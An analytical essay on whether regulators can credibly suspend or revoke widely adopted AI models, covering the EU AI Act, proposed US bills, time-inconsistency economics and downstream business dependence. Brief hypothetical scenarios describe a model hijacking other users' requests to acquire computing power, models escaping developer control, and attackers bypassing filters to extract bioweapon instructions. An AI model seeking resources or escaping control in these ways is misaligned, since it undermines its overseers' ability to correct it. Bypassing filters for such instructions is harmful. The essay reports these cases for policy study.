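# Can a widely used AI model still be revoked? Downstream dependence and the credibility of suspension

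## What revoking a deployed model involves

A deployed AI model is one that people outside the company that made it can use. Governments have begun to order such models off the market, or to ask legislatures for the power to do so. By the time an order comes, thousands of businesses may have built products on the model, and the order stops those products too. A regulator who foresees that damage may hesitate to give the order, and a developer who expects this hesitation has less reason to fear it. The severity of the problem depends a good deal on practical details, such as who holds a copy of the model and how much of it an order takes away.

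### The chain from developer to user

Khanmigo is a tutoring program for schoolchildren that Khan Academy, an American education non-profit, launched in 2023. The first version ran on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI trained. Training a language model produces weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's weights, which are stored in data centres that Microsoft runs. When a pupil asks Khanmigo for help with fractions, Khan Academy's software adds instructions about how a tutor should behave and sends the whole text to the model through an API, an interface that lets one company's program send requests to another's. The answer comes back the same way. A school district may have paid for the service, and its teachers may have planned lessons around it. The service therefore involves five parties: a developer (OpenAI), a cloud host (Microsoft),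 an application builder (Khan Academy), a business customer (the district) and an end user (the pupil).

In *Deployment corrections*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) use Khanmigo, Slack and Gmail as examples of the lower end of this chain and warn that a developer may have trouble keeping track of it. Some parties run their own copy of the model while others only send it requests, and the users of somebody else's application are harder to identify than the developer's own paying customers. OpenAI knows that Khan Academy is a customer, but it may well not know about the district, let alone the pupil.

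A downstream business is an organization whose product or work runs on a model that another company develops. Examples include non-profits such as Khan Academy and accounting firms whose staff do their drafting in a chatbot. Dependence is the loss such a business would still suffer if the model became unavailable and it switched to the best substitute it could get in time. If Khan Academy could move its tutor to another company's model by the next morning, with slightly worse explanations of fractions, its dependence would be small, even if the tutor now uses GPT-4 for every question.

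### What an order can take away

A suspension is a temporary order to stop offering a model, and the authority that issued it can lift it. A revocation is a lasting withdrawal of permission to offer the model. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, distinguishes withdrawing an AI system, which means stopping its further supply, from recalling it, which means getting it back from the people who have it or disabling it for them. The term "recall" comes from product law, where the difference is large because customers still have a faulty car seat after sales stop. The difference nearly disappears for GPT-4, which customers such as Khan Academy use through an API, because shutting off the API both stops further supply and disables the model for existing customers.

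Developers also retire models themselves. Usually they give notice and replace the model with a newer one, but some withdrawals are hasty. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it generated false information. O'Brien and colleagues cite both cases to show that companies do withdraw harmful or unreliable models, but recognize that the cases offer limited reassurance because nobody had had time to build much on either model.

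A restriction is milder than any of these. The model remains available, but without some feature, for fewer purposes, or to fewer people.

Orders also differ in reach. They may cover one version of a model or a developer's whole range, and apply to all customers or only some. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes one set of US officials working to phase out government use of models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, over six months, while another set tried to widen agencies' access to Anthropic's technology. The phase-out would remove the whole range, but only for government users. An order aimed at some customers can affect all of them if the developer cannot tell them apart. The US order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according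 to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), so it switched both models off for everybody.

An order against one version of a model can also make earlier versions unavailable. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a model hijacks other users' requests to get itself more computing power. The developer shuts it down and won't replace it with an earlier model until it has checked whether the earlier ones would do the same. Until then, a downstream business that had planned to fall back on last year's version couldn't do so.

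### Hosted models and released weights

All this assumes that someone can shut the model off. That is possible for a hosted model, which customers use only through the developer's servers or a partner's. The developer disables access centrally, and every product that depends on the model loses it at once. If a partner holds a copy of the weights, the partner must act too, which is why O'Brien and colleagues want contracts that oblige such partners to follow a shutdown decision.

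Revocation is much less effective once a developer has released a model's weights. When Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in 2023, anyone who accepted its licence could download them and run the model on their own machines. An order to Meta could stop new downloads from Meta but do little else. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their proposal because the restrictions they discuss are "largely unenforceable" for them. A developer also has no control over a stolen copy.

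Dependence is the main barrier to revocation only for hosted models, which the regulator can stop but may not want to because of the disruption to users. With released weights, businesses that have their own copies would go on using them, so they would lose little and the regulator would achieve little. This distinction is not absolute, because many businesses rent an open model from a cloud company instead of running it themselves, and most large deployments run on computing clusters that cloud companies own. A government could pressure those companies to stop running the model. Their customers would then be as exposed as Khan Academy is, but anyone with enough hardware of their own could carry on, possibly including the people the government most wanted to stop.

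### Preparing a shutdown in advance

The phrase "deployment corrections" covers what a developer can do about a model that turns out to be dangerous when people are already using it. O'Brien and colleagues sort the options into five groups:

- restricting users, by blocking some or by admitting only those on an approved list;
- limiting how often anyone can use the model;
- removing capabilities or features, for instance by filtering outputs;
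- forbidding particular uses, such as high-stakes ones;
- shutting the model down, which can mean anything from taking it off the market to destroying it.

One reason to have so many options is that a developer should be more willing to act as a precaution if it can choose something short of a shutdown and spare most of its customers.

The report then applies a four-stage routine from cybersecurity, consisting of preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Because it includes downstream users in the preparation stage, it is an early statement of the view that developers must plan shutdowns with the businesses that a shutdown would hurt. Developers and their safety-critical customers should agree beforehand on what those customers will fall back on. Contracts should let the developer restrict or remove the model and should make exceptions to any guarantee of uninterrupted service, since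 a developer that owes its customers 99.9% availability, say, is under pressure to bring a dangerous model back early. When restricting or removing a model, the developer contacts the safety-critical customers first.

Restricting access to a model without removing it may fail in the very cases where the danger is greatest. In one of the report's scenarios, criminals and political operatives run swarms of agents on a company's model, and the company successfully responds by cutting the number of requests per hour for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services and energy firms. In another, attackers have found ways around a model's filters and are extracting instructions for making airborne rabies. The company considers keeping approved customers connected, but concludes that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts and removes the model for everyone.

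The authors acknowledge that dependence will make all this harder. As more people adopt a model and use it for more sensitive work, the authors expect developers to face stronger pressure not to act from customers, from shareholders "and possibly from regulators". They also acknowledge that contracts may settle who is liable without preventing harm, because a downstream business can promise to keep a backup and then maintain an inadequate one. They leave open how much damage withdrawing a model would do and how regulators could use existing powers to require fallbacks in high-risk industries. These are large gaps in a plan for withdrawing models safely, though little was available in 2023 to fill them.

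Later work on emergency response has mostly developed the government's role. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe how China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese guidelines from September 2025 set four severity levels for generative AI incidents and four response phases, from prevention to reconstruction. Elsewhere, the main addition is deadlines for reporting incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. California gives them 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

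Deadlines and severity scales should help an authority learn sooner that it has a reason to act, but they do less for the school district that relies on the model. Zhang and colleagues concentrate on the phases before an emergency, a focus they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. A business that loses its model overnight needs measures that help once the emergency has begun.

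### Who can give the order

On paper, the European Commission has the broadest power. Article 93, in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model (one that can serve many different tasks, such as GPT-4) where this is "necessary and appropriate". Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could use this power from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, did not change the article. A provider that does not comply with a request risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains that the Commission is the only enforcer of the Act's rules on these models and acts through its AI Office.

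Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model, with outside experts and access to the model if it needs them. Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if such an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about risk at Union level. The clause on withdrawal and recall does not repeat that condition. Before any request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" in which the provider can offer commitments. The Commission can make these binding and close the matter. Article 93 does not give businesses that use the model a notice period or a part in the dialogue.

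The United States has no comparable statute. The June 2026 order relied on export controls, which govern who may receive sensitive technology. In *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie who had not seen the order, expected it to rest partly on the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations' "deemed export" provisions can restrict a foreign national's access to technology even inside the United States. The Commerce Department lifted the controls later that month. Export controls can be imposed quickly, but they tend to restrict users by nationality, which has little to do with whether a model is safe to offer.

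Several bills would give the government a power closer to a purpose-built one. The FRONTIER Act, which the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) announced on 23 July, was still before a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Roughly, that means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model might do this by helping someone build a weapon or by escaping its developer's control, for example. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The power is therefore one of suspension,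 and the Secretary would have to make the finding again every three months to keep a model off the market for good.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would allow an order to cover only particular users, purposes or channels of access, so it could spare hospitals, for example. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover every fine-tuned version of the model, meaning any version that someone has trained further for their own purposes. A firm could therefore lose a version it had spent a year adapting to its own work. The order would bind anyone who knowingly acts in concert with the developer in the forbidden deployment. That seems to include a cloud host, but it is much less clear that it includes a stranger who downloaded open weights long before.

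The "kill switch" bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for companies that don't comply, Roll Call reports. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes nearest to licensing models, whereas the FRONTIER Act licenses evaluators. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

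Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would make a suspension order much harder to get. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case, and that no other agency could suspend a model. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

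Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would owe no deference to the department and would have to consider the harm an order would do "to the frontier developer, to users, and to the public". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in place. A judge would be unlikely to ignore that harm, since the department must prove the danger to win. Still, under this draft each new business that builds on a model would strengthen its developer's argument for keeping it on the market.

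## Why a regulator might not carry out its threat

Even if no statute told it to, a regulator would probably weigh the harm to a model's users, as Anthropic's draft bill would require of a judge. This could undermine the power to revoke. The argument has five premises:

1. Removing a model on which businesses have built products harms people other than its developer.
2. That harm grows as more businesses adopt the model.
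3. A regulator that weighs costs and benefits on the day will hold back if removal would do more harm than it prevents.
4. Developers foresee this.
5. Developers have little reason to obey a regulator if they do not expect it to carry out its threat.

If all five are true, the developers with the most widely used models have the least to fear from revocation, because the threat against them is not credible. A threat is credible when its targets expect the regulator to carry it out because doing so would still be worthwhile when the time came.

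### Time inconsistency

Economists call a policy time-inconsistent if it is best to announce beforehand but no longer best to carry out when the time comes. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, it is worth paying for dams to protect them. If people believed a government's announcement that it would never build the dams, they would live elsewhere. They don't believe it, so they build houses there, and army engineers then build the dams. Businesses that build products on a risky model are in much the same position as the people who build on the flood plain.

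Kydland and Prescott prove the point for two periods. Let x₁ and x₂ be what people do in each period, π₁ and π₂ the government's policies, and S a measure of social welfare that everyone accepts. People choose x₁ partly in the light of the π₂ they expect. A government that waits until the second period treats x₁ as fixed and chooses the π₂ at which a small change would no longer raise welfare:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0

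The best plan made in advance has to satisfy a longer condition:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The extra term is the effect of the later policy, π₂, on people's earlier choices, x₁, multiplied by the effect of those choices on welfare. With AI models, π₂ is the decision whether to revoke, and x₁ includes how carefully the developer tested the model before release. By the time the regulator decides, the testing is over, so the decision cannot improve it.

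A wiser or more far-sighted regulator would face the same difficulty. The officials in this theory already consider the whole future, but nothing makes them consider how people acted earlier because they expected a particular decision. Kydland and Prescott therefore favour rules over case-by-case discretion. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* says that without a binding rule, the public may treat official promises as "cheap talk". Patents show that such rules can last. Once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everybody copy it, yet governments still protect patents because they judge the rule by its effect on inventors.

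### Objections to the premises

Contrary to premise 1, removing a model may do little harm if organizations such as Khan Academy can quickly move to a close rival. But they have to switch before the loss causes harm, and a hospital has much less time than a marketing agency. Premise 1 is therefore true of only some models, and may stop being true of a model when a good competitor appears.

Premise 2 is too simple if it means that harm rises with the number of customers. If a model were suspended, a million people who use it to plan holidays would lose less than a few hospitals that use it to sort emergency patients. Customers also move on to newer versions, which makes the old one easier to remove. The number of customers still matters, though, because they would all need a replacement at the same time. Rival companies could probably take on one stranded business, but they might lack the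 computing capacity for ten thousand.

Premise 3 assumes that the regulator cares about the disruption, but the disruption may not affect it. An agency whose only task is safety loses nothing when an accounting firm's software stops working, and its officials would be blamed for a disaster they could have prevented. However, ministers and legislators control the agency's budget, and they hear from angry businesses. They don't hear from the people a shutdown has saved, because those people don't know it saved them. It therefore matters who holds the power to suspend a model. The FRONTIER Act would give it to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department also exists to promote American business.

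A regulator may also revoke a model even when doing so leaves the regulator worse off in the short term, so that developers believe its later threats. This is a serious objection to the idea that it would back down, since the same few developers will face the same regulator repeatedly. The objection is weaker if the officials expect to leave soon, because they would have to deal with the disruption, while their successors would benefit from the reputation.

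Premise 4 can hold even though developers can't be sure what a regulator will do. Kydland and Prescott's argument requires only partial predictability, and a developer can surely guess that officials will be slower to shut down a model that hospitals use. The uncertainty is a stronger objection to premise 5, because even a small chance of a very large loss can be a good reason to obey.

### An example with illustrative figures

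All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a regulator expects revocation to prevent 60 units of harm. It weighs this against the disruption to users but leaves out the developer's loss, as it might with any penalty.

| When the regulator decides | Harm avoided | Disruption | Does it revoke? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month after release | 60 | 5 | Yes |
| After two years, without preparation | 60 | 200 | No |
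| After two years, with preparation | 60 | 40 | Yes |

Preparation here means anything that helps users cope without the model, such as a tested substitute. It makes the threat of suspension credible again, even if the model is no more dangerous and the regulator is no more willing to disrupt users.

Now suppose that complying with the regulator's safety rules costs the developer 30, and that revocation would cost it 500. The developer complies if it thinks the chance of revocation is above 6%, because its expected loss from disobeying is then more than 30. In the second row, a developer that knew all the figures would put the chance at zero and ignore the rules, but it is unlikely to know them. If it sees a one-in-ten chance that the regulator will come to estimate the danger at more than 200, its expected loss from disobeying is 50, so the threat still deters it.

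Work on company crime implies a correction to the 6% rule. Hamdani and Klement (2008), in *Corporate Crime and Deterrence*, imagine a law firm worth 160 with two equal partners, John and Elizabeth. John could gain 30 by writing an opinion that helps to sell an illegal tax shelter. Each such offence has a 90% chance of leading to a conviction that destroys the firm and costs each partner 80. If Elizabeth is honest, John's offence would cost him 72 on average, so he refrains. If he expects her to offend, the firm already has a 90% chance of collapse, and his own offence would raise it only to 99%. That adds 7.2 to his expected loss, less than the 30 he would gain, so he offends too.

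An AI developer's decision to comply should depend on how much compliance reduces its risk of revocation. Suppose revocation would cost it 500, and it expects a 40% chance of revocation if it ignores the rules and a 36% chance if it follows them, because a political quarrel could lead to revocation anyway. Compliance would cost 30 but reduce its expected loss by only 20. A government that removes models for reasons unrelated to their developers' conduct can therefore weaken deterrence even if everyone believes its threats.

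### The incentive to become indispensable

Dependence protects developers from revocation, but they gain from it even if they don't worry about regulators, because customers who cannot easily leave keep paying. If disruption in the example grew in a straight line from 5 to 200, it would pass 60 between the seventh and eighth months. A developer that expected trouble with the regulator would want to win as many customers as possible before then. This motive would be hard to prove, since free trials and close integration with customers' software also help sell the product.

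The developer has a corresponding reason not to prepare. Cutting disruption from 200 to 40 would help its customers but expose the developer to a loss of 500 that it could otherwise avoid. It may still prepare if customers demand protection against ordinary outages.

Customers may have a similar incentive, but this is less clear. *Too many to fail*, a Bank of England working paper by Acharya and Yorulmazer, describes a comparable problem with bank closures. Surviving banks can buy the failed ones when there are only a few, but when many fail together, the regulator finds it best to rescue some or all of them. Each bank therefore gains by taking the same risks as the others, so that if it fails, others will fail with it. The incentive is stronger for small banks, which are not big enough to count on a rescue if they fail alone.

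A small accounting firm choosing an AI model is in a partly similar position to a bank. No regulator would spare a model for that firm's sake, but the firm can gain some protection by choosing the model that everybody uses, which a regulator is less likely to revoke. The firm gains less than a bank would, because a rescue can save a bank from its own losses, while a customer of a spared model merely keeps a service it was already paying for. If the regulator does revoke the model, the firm must compete with all the other customers for a replacement. Customers thus have good reason to spread their risk, although they may still end up on the same model simply because it is the best one.

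The little evidence from AI suggests that businesses will spread their work across several models. After the June 2026 order against Anthropic, Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* listed possible regulation among companies' reasons to keep their AI tools diversified. "You can't rely on something that could be switched off," Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote. These are predictions by analysts and journalists, and customers may have acted differently. If the predictions are right, carrying out a threat once makes the next one easier to carry out, because fewer businesses will depend on any single model. But Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economic research body, expected the order to favour open models, which are much harder to revoke.

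### The postponed TikTok ban

The US government wrote a threat to ban TikTok into law and then failed to carry it out. Congress passed a law in 2024 to ban the video app in the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The app went offline for several hours. Fortune (2026) reports that President Trump then signed an order on his first day in office to keep it running while his administration sought a sale.

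The TikTok law allowed one 90-day extension, and only on conditions such as certifying to Congress that a sale was under way (Michigan Public, 2025). By September, Trump had extended the deadline four times (The Express Tribune, *Trump extends TikTok ban deadline amid US-China divestiture deal talks*, 2025). Congress had in effect tried Kydland and Prescott's remedy, a rule with a date and a narrow exception, but it had to rely on a president with other aims to enforce it.

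It is hard to say how much of this was due to fear of disruption. Trump had promised during the campaign to "save" TikTok, as Tech Policy Press' *A TikTok Ban Timeline* notes, and the app became part of wider talks with China. He may have made the promise partly because the app was popular with voters. That would fit premise 3 only loosely, since the harm at stake was to the president's standing and no official seems to have weighed it against the danger to national security.

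The threat did not fail completely, though. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that ByteDance gave up control of TikTok's American business in January 2026 and kept nearly 20%. The deal valued the business at about $14 billion, roughly what analysts think it earns from advertising in a year. The ban lasted only a few hours but still seems to have cost ByteDance a great deal, as one would expect if the company feared a small chance of losing everything.

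### Arthur Andersen and the banks

In 2002 a court convicted Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest accounting firms, of obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron. The sentence was only a $500,000 fine and five years' probation. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees American stock markets, bars firms with felony convictions from auditing publicly traded companies. Andersen went out of business, and 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save those jobs. Prosecutors later decided against charging KPMG, another large accounting firm, over its marketing of tax shelters, and Hamdani and Klement judge that KPMG barely avoided going out of business too.

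The later case of HSBC is closer to revoking a licence. In 2012 the bank admitted serious failures in its money-laundering controls, which had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million through it. The House Financial Services Committee's *Too Big to Jail* (2016) uses internal Treasury emails to reconstruct how the government decided whether to prosecute. The Justice Department's money-laundering section recommended prosecution. A conviction would have obliged the American bank regulator to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking HSBC's US charter, and British regulators warned that even the threat of revocation could cause a global financial disaster. Senior officials overruled the section, and HSBC paid about $1.92 billion under an agreement that deferred prosecution.

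Republican staff wrote this account of a Democratic administration, and the committee never formally adopted it. The emails also suggest other motives. Britain's finance minister had complained that American authorities were treating British banks unfairly, so prosecution risked harming relations with Britain. But Attorney General Eric Holder told the Senate in 2013 that some banks were so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because doing so might harm the economy. He withdrew the remark two months later, saying that banks were "not too big to jail".

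The Treasury had told prosecutors that it could not meaningfully assess the effect on the financial system. They seem to have held back because of a fear that nobody had measured. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, argues that such fears are exaggerated, since no publicly traded company failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. He found 51 convicted companies, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*. Of these, 36 were still trading unchanged, and another 11 had merged or been bought on favourable terms. This is good evidence that many companies can survive a conviction, but weaker evidence about the companies that prosecutors spared, since prosecutors may have spared them because they expected them to collapse.

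Andersen's fall probably did not create the caution, either. The Intercept's *Eric Holder's Longtime Excuse for Not Prosecuting Banks Just Crashed and Burned* (2016) points out that Holder had written a memo in 1999 advising prosecutors to consider the economic damage of convicting a large company. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* attributes much of the caution to defence lawyers, who repeated the Andersen story until prosecutors moved away from convictions. An AI developer facing revocation would have the same reason to make the disruption sound as bad as possible, and it would know more about its customers than the regulator does.

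### Drug makers too important to exclude

The closest parallel comes from American health care. The inspector general of the US health department can exclude a company that commits fraud from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer people. The programmes then stop paying for anything the company supplies, so patients who rely on its products suffer too. The inspector general excluded 1,212 people and organizations in the six months to March 2026, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Exclusion Authority*. But exclusion "virtually never happens" to drug and device makers, according to *The Exclusion Illusion*, a paper by Ogden and Cook, two lawyers at WilmerHale, which is summarized on Mondaq.

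Daniel Levinson, then the inspector general, described the problem to the Senate in terms close to the five premises. Levinson (2011) explained that he had to weigh the risk of fraud against patients' access to care, and that some drug makers and hospital systems were so important that they "may believe that OIG [his office] would never exclude them". He worried that they would treat fines as a cost of doing business. Levinson was guessing at what the companies believed, but few enforcement officials have admitted so openly that their main threat might be empty.

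His chief counsel, Lewis Morris, told Armstrong, a journalist at *Pharmaceutical Executive*, that a convicted company might smugly think itself "just too precious" to exclude. Morris said makers of generic drugs could not use this defence, because another company could step in the next day. This illustrates both premise 1 and its main exception, since the officials' reluctance depended on whether patients had a substitute.

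Some settlements seem designed to avoid the sanction. The Justice Department announced that Pfizer's 2009 settlement over illegal marketing included $1.3 billion in criminal penalties and $1 billion in civil payments. According to Techdirt's *How Pfizer And The US Gov't Set Up A Fake Subsidiary*, the company that pleaded guilty was a remote subsidiary, created on the day of the deal so that Pfizer itself could stay in the programmes. LexBlog describes other drug and device makers doing the same with subsidiaries that were sometimes nearly defunct.

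Ogden and Cook nevertheless deny that the threat is empty. The health department must exclude a company after certain convictions, and exclusion would hurt a public programme but destroy the company. Companies therefore settle largely on the government's terms. Their paper takes the industry's side and argues for limiting exclusion, but its reasoning is sound and matches the 6% threshold in the example. Even a threat that makes companies settle may not prevent fraud, however. Morris named Pfizer, AstraZeneca and Lilly as companies that had come back with new problems after earlier settlements.

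Concern for patients was one possible reason for restraint, but Morris's office also considered innocent employees and a company's past record. Settlements also bring in money, unlike exclusion. Levinson told the Senate that the government's programme against health fraud had returned $6.80 for every dollar spent on it.

### Smaller sanctions and earlier action

The health officials responded by looking for penalties that would not affect patients. In 2008 they excluded three Purdue Frederick executives over the marketing of the painkiller OxyContin. Morris also proposed making a parent company sell an offending subsidiary within six months or face exclusion, so that a new owner would keep making the drugs.

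Fines and bans on executives could work for AI developers too. In the example, a fine of 100 with a 40% chance of being imposed would be enough to secure compliance, and no customer would lose the model. A regulator can also fine a developer again for the next offence, which avoids the problem Hamdani and Klement find with penalties that can be imposed only once. A forced sale is less promising. It makes sense for a company like OxyContin's maker, whose offence was its marketing and whose other products are just as useful under a new owner, but it would not make a model that helps people build weapons any less dangerous. A fine would not either, because the model would stay in use while the developer paid.

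Acting early avoids this difficulty. Kydland and Prescott's solution to the flood plain problem is a law against building there. The nearest equivalent for AI is to test a model before businesses can build on it, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require. A regulator could also limit the number of customers until it has finished its tests. Governments can move fast. The June 2026 order cut short a two-week introductory offer for Anthropic's newest models.

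The drawback of acting early is that much of the evidence about a model comes from people using it. One month after release, the regulator in the example might estimate the harm avoided at 3 instead of 60, and even a disruption of 5 would outweigh that. To suspend a model that early, the regulator would have to act on little evidence, and it would sometimes remove a harmless one. Once a model has been in use for two years, early action is no longer possible. If the danger is too serious for a fine, the regulator's best hope is then to reduce the disruption of 200 that suspension would cause.

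## What makes a business dependent on a model

In the example, suspending a two-year-old model would cause 200 units of disruption. A real total would combine thousands of separate losses, and two businesses that use a model equally often could lose very different amounts. A marketing agency that writes all its copy with a model could perhaps switch to a rival in an afternoon, while a bank that uses the same model to check suspicious payments may have nobody left who can check them by hand.

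### The parts of dependence

A business's loss depends mainly on how critical the task is, how good the best substitute is and how long the switch takes. Suppose the task is worth v a day, the model is unavailable for H days, and the business needs T of those days to switch. The task stops during the switch, and the substitute then delivers a fraction q of the original value. Apart from the cost of the switch itself, the loss is:

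L = vT + v(1 − q)(H − T)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the task is worth 10 a day to both a translation agency and an insurer. The agency can switch in 5 days, but its substitute is only 90% as good as the original. The insurer's substitute is just as good as the original but takes 40 days to install and test.

| Loss to | 45-day suspension | A year without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Translation agency | 90 | 410 |
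| Insurer | 400 | 400 |

A mediocre substitute that customers could start using the next morning would make a 45-day suspension order under the FRONTIER Act much easier to bear, because the speed of the switch matters most in a suspension. It would help less if the model were permanently revoked, because the quality of the substitute would then matter more.

The formula treats every day without the model as equally harmful, which is often wrong. A payroll company can be a day late without doing much harm, but after a week its clients' staff may be unable to pay their rent. The formula also assumes the business knows it depends on the model. If a supplier uses the model without saying so, the business can't prepare and will spend the first few days finding out why its software has stopped.

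### What ties a business to one model

Some of the ties are technical. A company such as Khan Academy refines its instructions to a model by trial and error, perhaps adding a sentence when its AI tutor gives away answers too soon. Another model may need different instructions. Agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks in several steps, are usually harder to move to another model. Their builders connect them to databases, calendars and payment systems, sometimes through features that only one provider offers.

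Fine-tuning makes a business more dependent on a model. A fine-tuned version of a hosted model normally stays on the developer's servers and becomes unavailable when the original does. The business may still have its training data, but it cannot extract what the model learned from that data and add it to another model. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) compares modular products to Lego bricks, which keep their shape when taken apart, and AI models to a blended soup. To replace the lost version, the business would have to fine-tune a new model and test the result.

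How a business tests its model affects how easily it can switch to another. A business with a thousand realistic test cases can check a replacement quickly, while one that relied on its staff's impressions has to evaluate it from scratch. But many developers now use one model to grade another's answers, and if the suspended model was the grader, the business loses its tests when it needs them to check a replacement.

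Certification may soon also make models harder to replace. The EU AI Act requires documentation, human oversight and conformity checks for high-risk AI systems, although the Digital Omnibus postponed the main duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. A business that replaces the model inside such a system may have to repeat part of this work, so rules meant to make AI safer could delay its move away from an unsafe model. Contracts can also cause delays if, for example, a law firm needs its clients' permission before sending their documents to a new company.

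A business may depend on a model mainly because it has lost the means to work without one. Many businesses did the same work without AI a few years ago, and some could do it again. Others have dismissed the people who knew how or switched off the older software.

### Shelby's four tiers

In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) sorts a firm's AI components by what would happen if the firm lost them. The scheme builds on British financial regulators' existing rules. These require firms to identify their important services, set an "impact tolerance" (the maximum tolerable disruption) for each, and show that they could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible crisis.

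For each AI component, Shelby considers how badly its loss would damage an important service and whether the firm has another way to provide that service. A component is "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model or provider within an acceptable time and with acceptable effort. It is "degradable" if the service could fall back on something more limited, such as manual work, without exceeding the impact tolerance. It is "irreducible" if there is no workable fallback.

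| Tier | Criticality | Fallback | Shelby's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | None | Inform the board, plan an exit and try to create a substitute |
| 2 | High | Another model or a reduced service | Rehearse the fallback |
| 3 | Low | None | Make sure the model does not spread into critical work |
| 4 | Low | Another model | Ordinary monitoring |

One of Shelby's examples is a financial firm that uses a language model as an assistant to answer customers' first questions. The service is important, but the firm still has a contact centre with enough staff to take over, so the assistant belongs in Tier 2. The danger is that the assistant works so well that the firm cuts the contact centre. The assistant would then move towards Tier 1 even though the model had not changed.

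In another example, a firm has replaced the fixed rules that flagged suspicious transactions with a machine-learning model. If it has shut down the old rules engine and has no other method, the model belongs in Tier 1. Shelby suggests keeping a set of rules as a fallback and updating it regularly, because criminals change their methods and rules two years out of date would probably miss many suspicious transactions.

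Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if a firm has written it down but no longer has the staff or skills to use it. A regulator that asks firms whether they have a fallback may therefore get a misleading answer even from honest firms. The regulator would learn more by watching them work without the model for a day.

These examples are stylized, and Shelby does not estimate how many firms are in each tier. The tiers also apply to one firm at a time. A bank might put its assistant in Tier 2 because it can hire temporary call-centre workers, but find that every other bank is trying to hire them at the same time. Shelby acknowledges that only an authority with a view of the whole sector could assess this risk.

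A firm can make a similar mistake about its own exposure. Shelby describes a firm that uses one provider's model for its customer assistant, several internal tools and the checking of new customers' documents. Perhaps none of these uses is critical alone, but the firm would lose them all at once if the model were suspended.

### Hidden and nested dependence

Firms can classify only the models they know about. Shelby points out that AI often comes built into a purchased product, or a team adds it to a workflow without recording it in the firm's register.

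Hopkins and colleagues represent these chains as directed graphs. Each node is a model or dataset, with an arrow leading to anything built with it. In one of their examples, a hiring tool relies on a model that predicts the quality of candidates. That model relies on a text-extraction tool, which relies on a program that reads scanned documents. The company selling the hiring tool presumably knows who supplies the prediction model, but it is much less likely to know who supplies the scanning program, three steps away, so it would not plan for losing that program.

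Hopkins and colleagues use "dispersed control" to describe a company controlling only part of the chain behind its product. Formally, the owner of a component v can change how it is made from its inputs, and control over v is m-dispersed if others could change components up to m steps earlier in a way that no change by the owner could undo. An update to a base model might have this effect, and withdrawing the model is an extreme case. The definition covers only whether the owner could restore v's old behaviour exactly, but how close the owner could get, and how soon, matters more for measuring dependence. A hiring tool left with a slightly worse scanning program would meet the definition, though its users might never notice.

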